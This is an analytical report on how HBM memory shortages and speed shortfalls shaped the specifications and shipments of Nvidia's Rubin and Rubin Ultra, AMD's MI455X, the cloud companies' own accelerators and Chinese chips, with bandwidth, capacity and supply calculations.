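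Nvidia disputed the January report, but the two accounts hardly conflict. On January 13, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay* added a comment from an Nvidia spokesperson, who said the company's HBM4 partners "remain on track for production shipments in the second half of this year". (The headline mistakenly gives the year as 2025.) TrendForce expected mass production of HBM4 to begin between late March and early in the second quarter, which is earlier than the date Nvidia defended. The memory could be a quarter late by TrendForce's reckoning and still arrive in time for racks in August.

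Later evidence suggests that some of the other causes TrendForce gave were not lasting problems. The NVL72's published network bandwidth rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s (PCWPlus.hu, *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*), so the new network hardware seems to have worked in the end. The largest cloud companies put Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Cooling and power therefore do not appear to have delayed installation much, though they could have delayed the design earlier in the year.

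NVLink, the connection between the GPUs inside a rack, also missed its target. Its bandwidth fell 17 percent, from 3.6 to 3.0 TB/s per GPU. NVLink contains no HBM, so the memory shortage is not an obvious explanation for the reduction.

### Who supplies the HBM4?

In January, TrendForce thought Samsung was most likely to pass Nvidia's validation tests first. Samsung builds its HBM4 with a newer DRAM process than its rivals use and makes the base die in its own advanced chip factory, which should allow higher speeds. SK Hynix already had contracts, and TrendForce expected it to keep the largest share of all HBM supply in 2026.

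SemiAnalysis later estimated that SK Hynix would supply about 70 percent of the HBM4 for the Rubin racks and Samsung the other 30 percent, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. Micron had reportedly dropped out as an HBM4 supplier and would supply the LPDDR5X beside the CPU instead. This appears to conflict with KeyBanc's account, in which Micron was one of the two makers failing to deliver enough HBM. The accounts could both be true if Nvidia had planned on Micron's HBM4 and then had to do without it.

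### How Rubin's memory got slower

Nvidia raised Rubin's bandwidth target twice before lowering it. The first four rows below come from Windows Report, and the last comes from Nvidia's current specification. With eight stacks, each Gbps of pin speed adds 2.048 TB/s of bandwidth.

| When | Bandwidth per GPU | Pin speed this requires |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, target | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gbps |
| September 2025, target | 20.5 TB/s | 10.0 Gbps |
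| January 2026, announced at CES | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gbps |
| Before launch, reported for early shipments | about 20 TB/s | 9.8 Gbps |
| Current specification | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gbps |

The first target was well below the 8 Gbps in JEDEC's standard, but the January target was a third above it. TrendForce says Nvidia told the memory makers in the third quarter of 2025 that it needed more than 11 Gbps. This is slightly more than 22 TB/s requires, presumably to leave a safety margin. All three makers had to change their designs and submit new samples.

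Memory suppliers seem not to have met Nvidia's bandwidth goal for Rubin in volume. Windows Report, citing the hardware site TechPowerUp, says the figure was reduced to about 20 TB/s because suppliers had difficulty reaching that goal. The final figure is lower still. Nvidia changed it on its product pages and in its data sheet in September without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). The company officially commented on the change at the end of October, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) describes the new numbers as Rubin's final specifications, so Nvidia looks unlikely to raise them later for this version of the chip.

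The published memory bandwidth of a full NVL72 rack fell from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s. Its memory capacity stayed at 20.7 TB, and its rated computing speed did not change. For work that depends entirely on bandwidth, the reduction is equivalent to removing about eight of the rack's 72 GPUs. The loss is much smaller for prefill or training.

The HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller system with eight GPUs, lost more. Its bandwidth fell by 26 percent, from 176 to 130 TB/s, and its capacity fell from 2.3 to 2 TB. With all eight stacks in use on each GPU, 130 TB/s would mean a pin speed of 7.9 Gbps, about the JEDEC rate, but slower memory would not explain the lower capacity. Nvidia may be using seven 36 GB stacks per GPU, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. Seven stacks would explain both changes, since they give 2.0 TB for the system and reach 130 TB/s at 9.1 Gbps per pin. If so, Nvidia can sell packages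 with one faulty stack, which it would otherwise have to throw away along with two expensive processor dies.

### Too little memory, or memory that is too slow?

Memory makers cannot process enough wafers, and the resulting shortage of bits affects every buyer of DRAM. Stacks that run too slowly are a separate problem, which affects the customer that required the higher speed. A stack can fail Nvidia's speed test and still store its full 36 GB. AMD's MI455X, Rubin's main competitor, needs less than 8 Gbps per pin, so it could in principle use stacks that are too slow for Rubin.

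The remedies also differ, because Nvidia can get more usable stacks by lowering its speed requirement, without anyone processing another wafer. The makers don't publish their yields, so suppose for illustration that they finish 800 stacks, of which 480 can run at 10.7 Gbps and 680 at 9.4 Gbps. At eight stacks per GPU, Nvidia can build 60 GPUs with the higher requirement and 85 with the lower one. Each GPU has 13 percent less bandwidth, but all of them together have 24 percent more. Lowering the requirement raises total bandwidth whenever it lets Nvidia build at least 15 percent more GPUs, and any increase in the number of GPUs raises total computing speed. The reduction therefore seems sensible, though buyers who planned around 22 TB/s may disagree.

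Most of the evidence from early 2026 suggests that Rubin was limited mainly by the speed of HBM4 rather than by the supply of DRAM. Memory makers were redesigning their HBM4 to meet Nvidia's new requirement, while Nvidia was able to order more HBM3E for Blackwell. The B300 carries 288 GB, the same as Rubin, so replacing a missing Rubin with a B300 saves no memory, and Blackwell could not have filled the gap so easily if DRAM supply had been the main limit. Nvidia also kept 288 GB per GPU in the NVL72 and accepted lower memory speed. If it had had fast enough memory but too little of it, it would more likely have reduced the capacity.

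By autumn, the quantity of memory probably mattered more than its speed, since Rubin was still scarce after Nvidia had relaxed the speed requirement. A Korean report from August, summarized in AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin* (2026), already treated the HBM suppliers as the limit on Nvidia's growth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy memory reached $160 billion that month, which is eight times Rubin's revenue in the following quarter. Kress said in November that the company's supply agreements run through the end of the decade. These agreements secure Nvidia a larger share of the memory supply but don't make the memory faster.

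### The memory beside the CPU

Short supply is a more straightforward explanation for limits on the LPDDR5X in the SOCAMM modules beside each Vera CPU, because this memory doesn't need to be nearly as fast as HBM4. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) reports that Nvidia used to list 1.5 TB per CPU and now lists "up to" 1.5 TB. The new wording allows systems with less memory, but it doesn't show that Nvidia has halved the amount or how much a typical customer receives.

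An NVL72 rack has 36 CPUs, which together hold 54 TB of LPDDR5X at full capacity. Halving that would cut the rack's total memory from about 75 to 48 TB and save 15 million GB across Nvidia's 40,000-GPU reference site. If LPDDR5X takes about as much silicon per gigabyte as DDR5, the same wafers could instead yield 5 million GB of HBM. That would be enough for about 17,000 more Rubin GPUs, provided memory makers could also stack and test it all.

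Users would notice the difference mostly when they returned to a long conversation whose KV cache the operator had stored in LPDDR5X. The cache for a 128,000-token conversation with Llama-3-70B takes up 42 GB, so 1.5 TB can hold 35 such caches and half that amount can hold 17. Reading one back at 1.2 TB/s takes about 0.04 seconds. If the operator has deleted it to make room, a Rubin GPU has to process the whole conversation again, which takes at least 4.5 seconds at its full rated 16-bit speed. The operator can also move the cache to flash storage, which is slower than LPDDR5X but usually much better than starting over.

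The smaller amount might make little difference for short conversations, or for training jobs that keep their data in HBM. Smaller modules in every socket could preserve the 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth, while empty sockets would reduce it. Because SOCAMM modules are removable, an operator could fit larger ones once memory is cheaper.

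## Why is Nvidia's Rubin Ultra getting less memory?

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra, the follow-on to Rubin planned for the second half of 2027, with 1 TB of HBM4E per GPU. By August 2026 it was reportedly testing versions with 256 GB and 192 GB, both less than Rubin's 288 GB. The memory shortage is only part of the reason. The largest cut came when Nvidia reportedly gave up on a package with four processor dies because it was too hard to manufacture.

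### From 1 TB to 192 GB

Nvidia first presented Rubin Ultra at its GTC conference in March 2025. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra With Next-Gen Vera CPUs* that it would have up to 1 TB of memory and four "reticle-sized" dies, compared with Rubin's two. Each die is about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure.

Nvidia showed boards for Rubin Ultra in March 2026. heise's *Kyber Rack* described it as having four processor dies and 16 stacks of HBM4E totaling 1 TB, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* called it the first AI accelerator with a terabyte of memory. But Wccftech thought the chips on display looked too square for that design and more like two dies with eight stacks.

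SemiAnalysis reported in June that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. The new version has two processor dies and eight memory stacks.

On August 4, TrendForce wrote that Nvidia had planned to use 12-high HBM4E stacks but was now also evaluating 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4. Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, cites a report from the same week by the news site The Information that Nvidia had tested at least three samples, some with 192 or 256 GB. On September 8, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported that Nvidia was moving toward the 8-high design.

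Nvidia has publicly confirmed the 1 TB design but none of the reductions. It told Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact" in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), without saying whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. A week later, TechNews' *輝達破除 Rubin Ultra 延遲傳聞，單季營收近千億美元大摩仍投資半導體首選* (2026) credited the company with dispelling rumors of a delay. In November, Nvidia described its roadmap as "on track", and Kerravala wrote after the earnings call that Rubin Ultra was still due in 2027. These statements are about dates, so all of them would be consistent with a 192 GB chip arriving in 2027.

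The closest thing to confirmation is Nvidia's agreement to develop HBM4 and HBM4E in several configurations with SK Group, SK Hynix's parent company. Kwon says Nvidia had not settled the final specification or price and could still change the design before launch.

### Where the memory went

The capacity formula matches both the announced figure and the reported samples. The table assumes 4 GB dies for HBM4E and, as in Rubin, 3 GB dies for HBM4.

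| Design | Stacks × dies × GB per die | Memory per GPU | Reduction | Memory per processor die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As announced, four processor dies | 16 × 16 × 4 | 1,024 GB | | 256 GB |
| Two processor dies | 8 × 16 × 4 | 512 GB | 512 GB | 256 GB |
| 12-high HBM4E | 8 × 12 × 4 | 384 GB | 128 GB | 192 GB |
| 8-high HBM4E | 8 × 8 × 4 | 256 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| 8-high HBM4 | 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 GB | 64 GB | 96 GB |

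The last two rows match the sizes that The Information reported, which suggests that the samples were TrendForce's two 8-high options. The remaining option, 12-high HBM4, would give 288 GB, the same as Rubin. Other combinations can also produce the reported sizes. For instance, four 12-high stacks of HBM4E hold 192 GB, but they would have half the connections and so half the bandwidth. TrendForce says faster memory is Nvidia's main aim for this chip.

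Counted in this order, the loss of eight stacks accounts for 62 percent of the missing 832 GB. The move from 16-high to 12-high accounts for 15 percent, the move from 12-high to 8-high for another 15, and the smaller dies for 8. Those shares depend on the order, because a lower stack costs more memory when there are 16 of them. The ratios don't:

1/2 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 3/16

The fall from 1,024 to 192 GB is a bit misleading, because part of it comes from halving the number of processor dies. Memory per die falls from 256 to 96 GB, or by 63 percent instead of 81. This is still a third less than Rubin's 144 GB per die.

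### Which steps did the shortage cause?

The four-die package reportedly failed for mechanical reasons. Wccftech and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* both described a risk that such a large package would warp, leaving Nvidia with too few working units. SemiAnalysis cited "manufacturing execution concerns". *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* projected that each package would draw 3.6 kW, which would also have made cooling difficult.

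Wccftech expected Nvidia to place the smaller packages in pairs on the board, so that a system would keep all its processors and memory. If Nvidia does this, splitting the package saves no memory, because two GPUs with 512 GB each use as much HBM as one with 1,024 GB. The shortage is therefore an unlikely reason for the split.

It is harder to say when Nvidia moved from 16-high to 12-high stacks. TrendForce says 12-high HBM4E was the baseline from 2025 until mid-2026, while Nvidia was still advertising 1 TB. But 16 stacks of 12 dies would need 5.3 GB per die to reach 1 TB, and the largest die in the HBM4 standard holds 4 GB. Nvidia may have announced a 16-high design while planning around a safer 12-high one.

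Bonding yield is the most likely reason for choosing the shorter stack. If 97 percent of layers bond correctly, 69 percent of 12-high stacks work but only 61 percent of 16-high ones. A failed 16-high stack also wastes more dies. This problem would exist even if DRAM were plentiful, though the shortage makes the wasted dies more expensive.

The shortage matters most for the move toward 8-high stacks, for which TrendForce gives two reasons. Memory makers will have too few wafers to meet demand for HBM in 2027, and nobody yet knows when 12-high HBM4E will pass validation or how quickly its yields will improve. Using fewer layers addresses the wafer shortage and may help with validation and yields. Falling back to HBM4 addresses validation and yields more directly, because makers already produce it in volume.

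Customers were still testing HBM4E in the autumn, although Samsung had sent out 12-high samples on May 29, according to *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin*. In *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026), TrendForce expected the test results from the second half of the year to determine the final specification.

Nvidia seems to have made a similar choice already. TrendForce reports that Nvidia decided to halve the SOCAMM memory in its Vera Rubin modules after concluding that LPDDR5X would stay scarce through 2027.

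Wang's report puts more weight on cost. A Wccftech headline gives Bernstein's estimate that HBM4 will reach $53 per gigabyte, somewhat above the $24–44 implied by TrendForce's price range for 2027. At $53, going from 384 to 256 GB saves about $6,800 per GPU. Bernstein's $9.1 million for a Rubin rack is about $126,000 for each of its 72 GPUs, including their share of the CPUs and networking. If Rubin Ultra sells for a similar price, the saving is only about 5 percent of that price, which seems small for removing a third of the memory. Nvidia could gain far more by using the spare DRAM in additional GPUs.

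### Two GPUs or three?

Within one memory generation, TrendForce says, the number of layers determines the trade-off between the memory in each GPU and the number of GPUs Nvidia can ship. With eight stacks per GPU, the arithmetic is:

2 GPUs × 8 stacks × 12 dies = 192 dies

3 GPUs × 8 stacks × 8 dies = 192 dies

The DRAM dies for two GPUs with 384 GB each can therefore supply three with 256 GB each. Total memory is 768 GB either way, but three GPUs together have 50 percent more bandwidth and computing speed than two.

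Shorter stacks are also slightly more likely to work. If 99 percent of layers bond correctly, 92 percent of 8-high stacks work, compared with 89 percent of 12-high ones, so the same DRAM supplies about 56 percent more GPUs, rather than the 50 percent gained from using fewer layers alone. Using 3 GB dies would increase the number of GPUs further. A 192 GB GPU needs half as many bits as a 384 GB one, though probably somewhat more than half the silicon, because part of every HBM die is used for wiring and control circuits regardless of its capacity.

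To build the third GPU, Nvidia also has to obtain two more processor dies, eight more base dies and additional advanced packaging, and the customer has to power and cool it. If any of these is scarcer than DRAM, Nvidia will not be able to use the freed memory to build another GPU.

By Bernstein's figures, the 256 GB in that third GPU costs about $13,600 and supports roughly $126,000 of sales. This gives Nvidia a strong reason to prefer shorter stacks while memory is scarce. But TrendForce describes higher shipments as Nvidia's second priority, after faster memory.

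The cancelled package helps explain that order. The four-die chip was supposed to deliver about 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, twice as many as Rubin. With two dies, it would roughly match Rubin unless Nvidia finds improvements elsewhere. Faster memory would then be the main reason to buy Rubin Ultra.

### Why a lower stack need not be slower

Adding DRAM dies to a stack does not add data connections, so an 8-high stack and a 12-high stack deliver the same bandwidth at the same pin speed. A shorter stack is also easier to cool, which may help it reach high speeds.

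The choice between HBM4 and HBM4E has a much larger effect. TrendForce expects HBM4E to run at 14–16 Gbps per pin and an improved HBM4 at 11–12 Gbps. If HBM4E keeps HBM4's number of connections, eight stacks would give the following:

| Memory | Pin speed | Bandwidth per GPU | Compared with Rubin's 19.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4E, any height | 14–16 Gbps | 28.7–32.8 TB/s | 49–71% more |
| Improved HBM4, any height | 11–12 Gbps | 22.5–24.6 TB/s | 17–28% more |

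*Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gave a memory bandwidth of about 32 TB/s for the original chip with 16 stacks. At the top of TrendForce's range, the new design would match that with half the stacks. Nvidia could therefore cut the capacity to a quarter of the announced 1 TB without losing bandwidth per GPU, if HBM4E arrives on time and at full speed. That is a significant condition, because Rubin's own memory missed its speed target.

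The base die can also raise the memory's speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* describes an Nvidia-designed base die with a promised bandwidth per stack up to 30 percent higher than standard HBM4E. Nvidia is offering it to companies that build their own chips and has not announced it for Rubin Ultra.

### What a smaller memory costs the user

With less memory per GPU, very large models need more GPUs. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, stored in half a byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. The original Rubin Ultra could just about have held it on one GPU. The same model needs three GPUs with 384 GB each, four with 256 GB or six with 192 GB, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) suggests that cloud providers may have to rethink how many GPUs they need for large models.

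Splitting a model over more GPUs also adds overhead, because the chips must exchange intermediate results for every token. An operator with many users can spread this overhead and the model's weights over a whole rack. A company that runs one private copy of a large model for a few employees can't, and may have to buy GPUs mainly for their memory.

Long conversations fill the remaining space quickly. DeepSeek R1's cache takes about 1 GB at 32,000 tokens, so at 400,000 tokens it takes about 12.5 GB. Suppose an operator runs one copy of R1, with its 670 GB of weights, on a rack of 72 GPUs:

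| Memory per GPU | Memory per rack | Conversations of 400,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 384 GB | 27.6 TB | 2,158 |
| 256 GB | 18.4 TB | 1,420 |
| 192 GB | 13.8 TB | 1,052 |

A rack with 256 GB per GPU holds about a third fewer conversations. When it is full, additional users have to wait, or the operator has to move some caches into slower memory. Halving the SOCAMM modules would reduce that slower memory too. AI agents make the shortage worse because an agent that pauses to run a program still needs its cache when it resumes.

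Less memory also makes training less flexible. Engineers can split a model across more chips or recompute intermediate results that no longer fit, but both take time the chips could have spent on useful work.

### The case for the smaller chip

A GPU that handles fewer conversations at once does not necessarily generate less text. If all users are active and their caches fill the memory, the GPU has to read nearly everything in memory for each new token. At 28.7 TB/s, reading 384 GB takes 13.4 milliseconds, while reading 256 GB takes 8.9. Each user on the 256 GB chip can therefore receive up to 112 tokens per second, compared with 75 on the 384 GB chip.

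For the R1 rack, the two effects almost cancel out:

2,158 users × 75 steps per second ≈ 161,000 tokens per second

1,420 users × 112 steps per second ≈ 159,000 tokens per second

By this estimate, removing a third of the memory reduces output by about 1 percent. More memory lets the operator serve more people at once, but each of them waits longer. The original 1 TB chip would have taken 32 milliseconds to read its full memory at 32 TB/s, limiting each user to about 31 tokens per second. Much of that terabyte would have been useful mainly for holding very large models and idle conversations.

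The smaller design looks even better if the DRAM it saves is used in more GPUs. Three racks with 256 GB per GPU use the same number of DRAM dies as two racks with 384 GB. The three racks hold almost as many conversations (4,260 compared with 4,316) and can produce 48 percent more text. So if memory limits the number of GPUs, 8-high HBM4E is probably the better choice for serving popular models.

This calculation favors the smaller chip in several ways. It counts only the time for memory reads, and including arithmetic and traffic between GPUs would reduce the advantage of faster reads. It also assumes that users are always active and that the weights take up little of the rack's memory. In the earlier Llama-3-70B example, the weights took up about half of a single Rubin chip's memory, and cutting capacity by a third reduced output by more than half.

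The 192 GB version is harder to justify. With HBM4 at 11–12 Gbps, it would have a third less memory than Rubin, about the same computing speed and at most 28 percent more bandwidth. A buyer without enough electricity to install extra GPUs might reasonably prefer Rubin for large models. Nvidia would have good reason to ship this version only if HBM4E failed its tests or DRAM became even scarcer than TrendForce expects.

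## What has it done to AMD's, cloud companies' and Chinese accelerators?

AMD began shipping its MI455X accelerator in the third quarter of 2026, as planned, and has announced no delay caused by memory. Several cloud companies are considering using less HBM in the chips they design. Chinese designers have the hardest problem, because US export controls keep them from buying HBM from the three main makers.

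### AMD kept its date

AMD sells the MI455X mainly in Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs that competes with Nvidia's NVL72. In November 2025, AMD expected Helios in the third quarter of 2026 (AMD, 2025). Chief executive Lisa Su said the same month that OpenAI would start deploying its first gigawatt of AMD chips in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*.

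Rumors of a delay were circulating by February, but AMD bluntly rejected them, according to HotHardware's *AMD Taps Samsung As Primary HBM4 Partner For Instinct MI455X AI GPUs*. On July 23 AMD (2026) announced that Helios was in production. By its November 3 earnings call, AMD was shipping the MI455X in volume, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running, according to Kovar's (2026) *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*.

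AMD's accelerator sales are still small next to Nvidia's. AMD forecasts revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter and expects AI accelerators to bring in more than server CPUs, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). If its other businesses stay at their third-quarter level, the forecast implies at least $6 billion in accelerator sales, including older models. Nvidia sold $20 billion of Rubin systems in the chip's first quarter.

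AMD's statements give dates and customers but not the number of GPUs, so a shortage could have reduced shipments without causing an official delay. According to Eastmoney, AMD's managers acknowledged that demand exceeds supply. They said they were trying to get more wafers, substrates, HBM and advanced packaging, but didn't single out memory as the tightest.

### More stacks, lower speed

AMD's launch slides (2026) list the MI455X with 432 GB of HBM4 and 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth. Because the chip has 12 stacks, it needs a pin speed of only 7.6 Gbps to reach that bandwidth. Each stack holds 36 GB, the same as Rubin's, but can run about a fifth slower.

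| | MI455X | Rubin in the NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stacks | 12 | 8 |
| Capacity | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Pin speed | 7.6 Gbps | 9.4 Gbps |
| GPUs from 2,400 stacks | 200 | 300 |
| Combined bandwidth of those GPUs | 4,660 TB/s | 5,760 TB/s |

The lower speed helped AMD while memory makers were struggling to produce fast HBM4. The JEDEC standard requires 8 Gbps, so any stack that meets it is fast enough for an MI455X. AMD was even able to raise its bandwidth target from 19.6 TB/s, or 6.4 Gbps per pin, to 23.3 TB/s and stay within the standard. Over the same period, Nvidia had to lower Rubin's bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, so the MI455X, which was going to have less bandwidth than Rubin, now has 21 percent more.

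AMD's design is at a disadvantage when DRAM itself is scarce. Each MI455X uses 12 memory stacks and each Rubin uses eight, so two MI455Xs use as many stacks as three Rubins, which together have 24 percent more bandwidth. A package with 12 stacks is also more likely to fail. If each stack has a 99.5 percent chance of surviving assembly, 94 percent of 12-stack packages will have no bad stack, compared with 96 percent of eight-stack packages.

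SGNL Intelligence's *NVIDIA's Rubin Is Late. Here's Who Wins and Who Gets Squeezed* (2026), an anonymous newsletter from March, argued that AMD could use the memory stacks that were too slow for Rubin. It put the MI455X's pin speed at 9.8 Gbps, apparently by assuming eight stacks. The correct figure is lower, which strengthens its case. But the argument is inferred from specifications, and AMD would still have to validate the stacks in its own package. Nvidia can also use slower memory. According to Circuits Assembly, TrendForce puts Rubin's pin speeds at 8–11.7 Gbps, so there may be few stacks that are too slow for every version of Rubin but fast enough for AMD.

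### The deal with Samsung

On March 18 Samsung (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with AMD that covers HBM4 for the MI455X and DDR5 for AMD's server CPUs. Samsung is to be the primary HBM4 supplier, as it was for the HBM3E in AMD's previous accelerators. Such memoranda are usually statements of intent, with volumes and prices left to later contracts.

Samsung's HBM4 is much faster than AMD's MI455X needs. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific gives the memory's top speed as 13 Gbps, or 3.3 TB/s per stack, while the MI455X uses 1.9 TB/s per stack. Samsung also supplies Nvidia, so it can send its fastest stacks there and slower ones to AMD while meeting both companies' specifications.

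The two companies also agreed to discuss having Samsung manufacture processors for AMD. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Samsung ink memory supply memorandum for EPYC and Instinct products*, AMD would get memory over the life of its products, and Samsung would get a chance to win a leading chip designer as a manufacturing customer. Samsung's contract chipmaking business is probably losing money, so AMD could bargain with manufacturing orders that many other memory buyers could not offer.

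### Does AMD have enough for 2027?

In August an analyst asked Su whether a chip with so much HBM left AMD exposed to rising memory prices. She replied that AMD had "very good visibility into HBM allocation" for what it expected to deliver in 2027, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). She also said AMD had enough supply to exceed its forecasts. In November the company said it had secured more supply, and it raised its 2027 growth forecasts for server CPUs and AI accelerators. Its inventory had grown from $8.5 billion to $11.5 billion in three months, mainly to prepare for data-center orders.

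AMD's planned deployments for 2027 would need a lot of memory. Kovar puts them at roughly 3 gigawatts. Nvidia's reference design for Rubin allows 2.5 kW of site power per GPU. If AMD's GPUs needed the same amount, 3 gigawatts would support 1.2 million MI455Xs, with 14.4 million HBM stacks holding about 520 million GB. The true figure is probably lower, since a GPU with more memory is likely to draw more power and some of the sites may use other AMD chips.

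AMD is more exposed to the price of HBM than Nvidia is. At the prices TrendForce expects for 2027, the memory in one MI455X would cost $10,400 to $19,000, compared with $6,900 to $12,700 for Rubin. On the same power assumption, AMD's HBM would cost $4.1–7.6 billion per gigawatt. The analyst Vivek Arya suggested on the August call that AMD earns at least $15 billion per gigawatt, and Su would say only that the figure was in the "double-digit billions". If AMD earned $15 billion with a gross margin of 50 percent, HBM at the top of the price range would use up the entire cost budget, leaving nothing for processors. AMD must therefore be paying less, earning more or fitting fewer GPUs into each gigawatt. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, said margins on AI accelerators were slightly below the company's average of 56 percent.

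AMD could also put less memory in each chip. Su said the benefit of the extra capacity depends on the workload, and that AMD could reduce it for customers who run medium-sized models. The simplest way would be to use 8-high stacks:

12 stacks × 8 dies × 3 GB = 288 GB

Such a chip would match Rubin's capacity and keep the full 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth, and the DRAM in two of today's MI455Xs would be enough for three of them. But it would lose the extra memory capacity, which is the feature AMD advertises most. A Helios rack has 31 TB of HBM, 50 percent more than an NVL72. AMD estimates that Helios produces up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar, but the estimate covers only one model and relies on projected rental prices.

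### The MI500 series

AMD still plans to release the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028. In November it said that work on the MI500 was going well and that it was tuning the chip with several leading AI labs for multi-gigawatt deployments. In its July announcement, AMD promised "next-generation" memory but did not give a capacity.

The MI500 should use HBM4E, so AMD could face the same problem as Nvidia with Rubin Ultra if that memory is late. The pin speed AMD chooses will matter a lot, and it could again choose a lower one if the design has many stacks. AMD can change the capacity more freely than Nvidia could, because it has not publicly promised a figure like Rubin Ultra's 1 TB.

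### Cloud companies' own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators for their own data centers, partly to depend less on Nvidia, but the memory shortage still affects them. Google's specification for Ironwood, the TPU it released in 2025, lists 192 GB of HBM, so SGNL Intelligence was wrong to write that Google's TPUs do not use HBM. Amazon's Trainium3 has 144 GB of HBM and Microsoft's Maia 200 has 216 GB. Meta's second-generation chip used LPDDR5 instead, which was enough for ranking posts and advertisements but is too slow for serving large language models well.

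Ironwood, Trainium3 and Maia 200 all use HBM3E, so they did not need the fast HBM4 that held Rubin back, but they compete for the same DRAM wafers.

TrendForce reported in August that several cloud providers were considering lower HBM capacities for their next in-house chips, according to Circuits Assembly. The companies, which Circuits Assembly doesn't name, may not go ahead. But the report is plausible because, as with Rubin Ultra, shorter stacks let the same memory supply equip more chips without lowering each chip's bandwidth. A cloud company is in a better position to make the cut than Nvidia because it knows which models its chip will run and how long the conversations are, while Nvidia has to sell one design to customers with very different needs.

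Broadcom develops custom accelerators with Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026) lists HBM, advanced wafers and substrates among the bottlenecks that could limit Broadcom's shipments. Even so, Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, more than triple the figure a year earlier, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the next. Those figures include networking chips, but the forecast growth of 30 percent in one quarter would be difficult if the custom accelerators were badly short of memory.

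Google has also signed a long-term agreement, worth billions of dollars a year, with Broadcom for TPUs and networking equipment. The agreement secures the chips, but Broadcom's warning about HBM implies that Google could still face a memory shortage.

### Who gets the memory?

A buyer's priority depends heavily on when it committed and how much it agreed to buy. Long-term agreements reserve much of the memory makers' output, and Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 by the end of October. A company now seeking memory for a new accelerator may find little left to buy from Samsung until 2028, even at a high price.

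Nvidia has the most money to commit. Its $160 billion in memory commitments is about three times the revenue AMD expects from all its products in 2026. Memory makers also take little risk that Nvidia will be unable to pay. Many agreements require deposits, which favor rich buyers because a startup may have to raise money for memory before it has sold a chip.

Joint development gives a buyer another kind of claim on memory supply. Engineers from the memory maker and the chip designer spend months adjusting a stack to one processor and testing it in the package. Once the stack passes, neither side can replace the other quickly, because a new supplier would have to go through the same tests. Su said AMD had worked with its memory partners for several years to prepare for the MI455X. Nvidia's agreement with SK Group to develop several configurations of HBM4 and HBM4E should have a similar effect.

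Memory makers also have reasons to keep smaller customers. A maker that sold all its HBM to Nvidia would be in a weak position when it next negotiated prices, and in serious trouble if Nvidia's orders fell. This probably helped AMD in its talks with Samsung.

The largest cloud companies can get HBM through several routes. Microsoft and Meta buy GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD and also design their own accelerators, so if one supplier runs short of memory, they can order more from another. Smaller cloud companies that depend on one supplier's GPUs don't have this option.

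### China's separate shortage

Chinese designers can't solve their HBM shortage by paying more, because in December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made abroad with American technology. The rule therefore applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, and it covered every kind of HBM in production at the time. HBM can still enter China inside a finished accelerator, but the US restricts those exports too. AMD recorded about $800 million in charges in the second quarter of 2025 because of restrictions on its MI308.

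Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, stockpiled foreign HBM before the controls took effect and depends on Chinese production, chiefly from CXMT, to replace it. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. It concluded that HBM, rather than processor dies, would limit Huawei's output.

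That forecast is more than a year old, and CXMT may have done better or worse, but it still gives a sense of scale. Each of the 910C's eight stacks holds 16 GB, so 2 million stacks would hold 32 million GB. This is as much HBM as 111,000 Rubin GPUs use, or about 6 percent of the estimate above for AMD's 2027 deployments.

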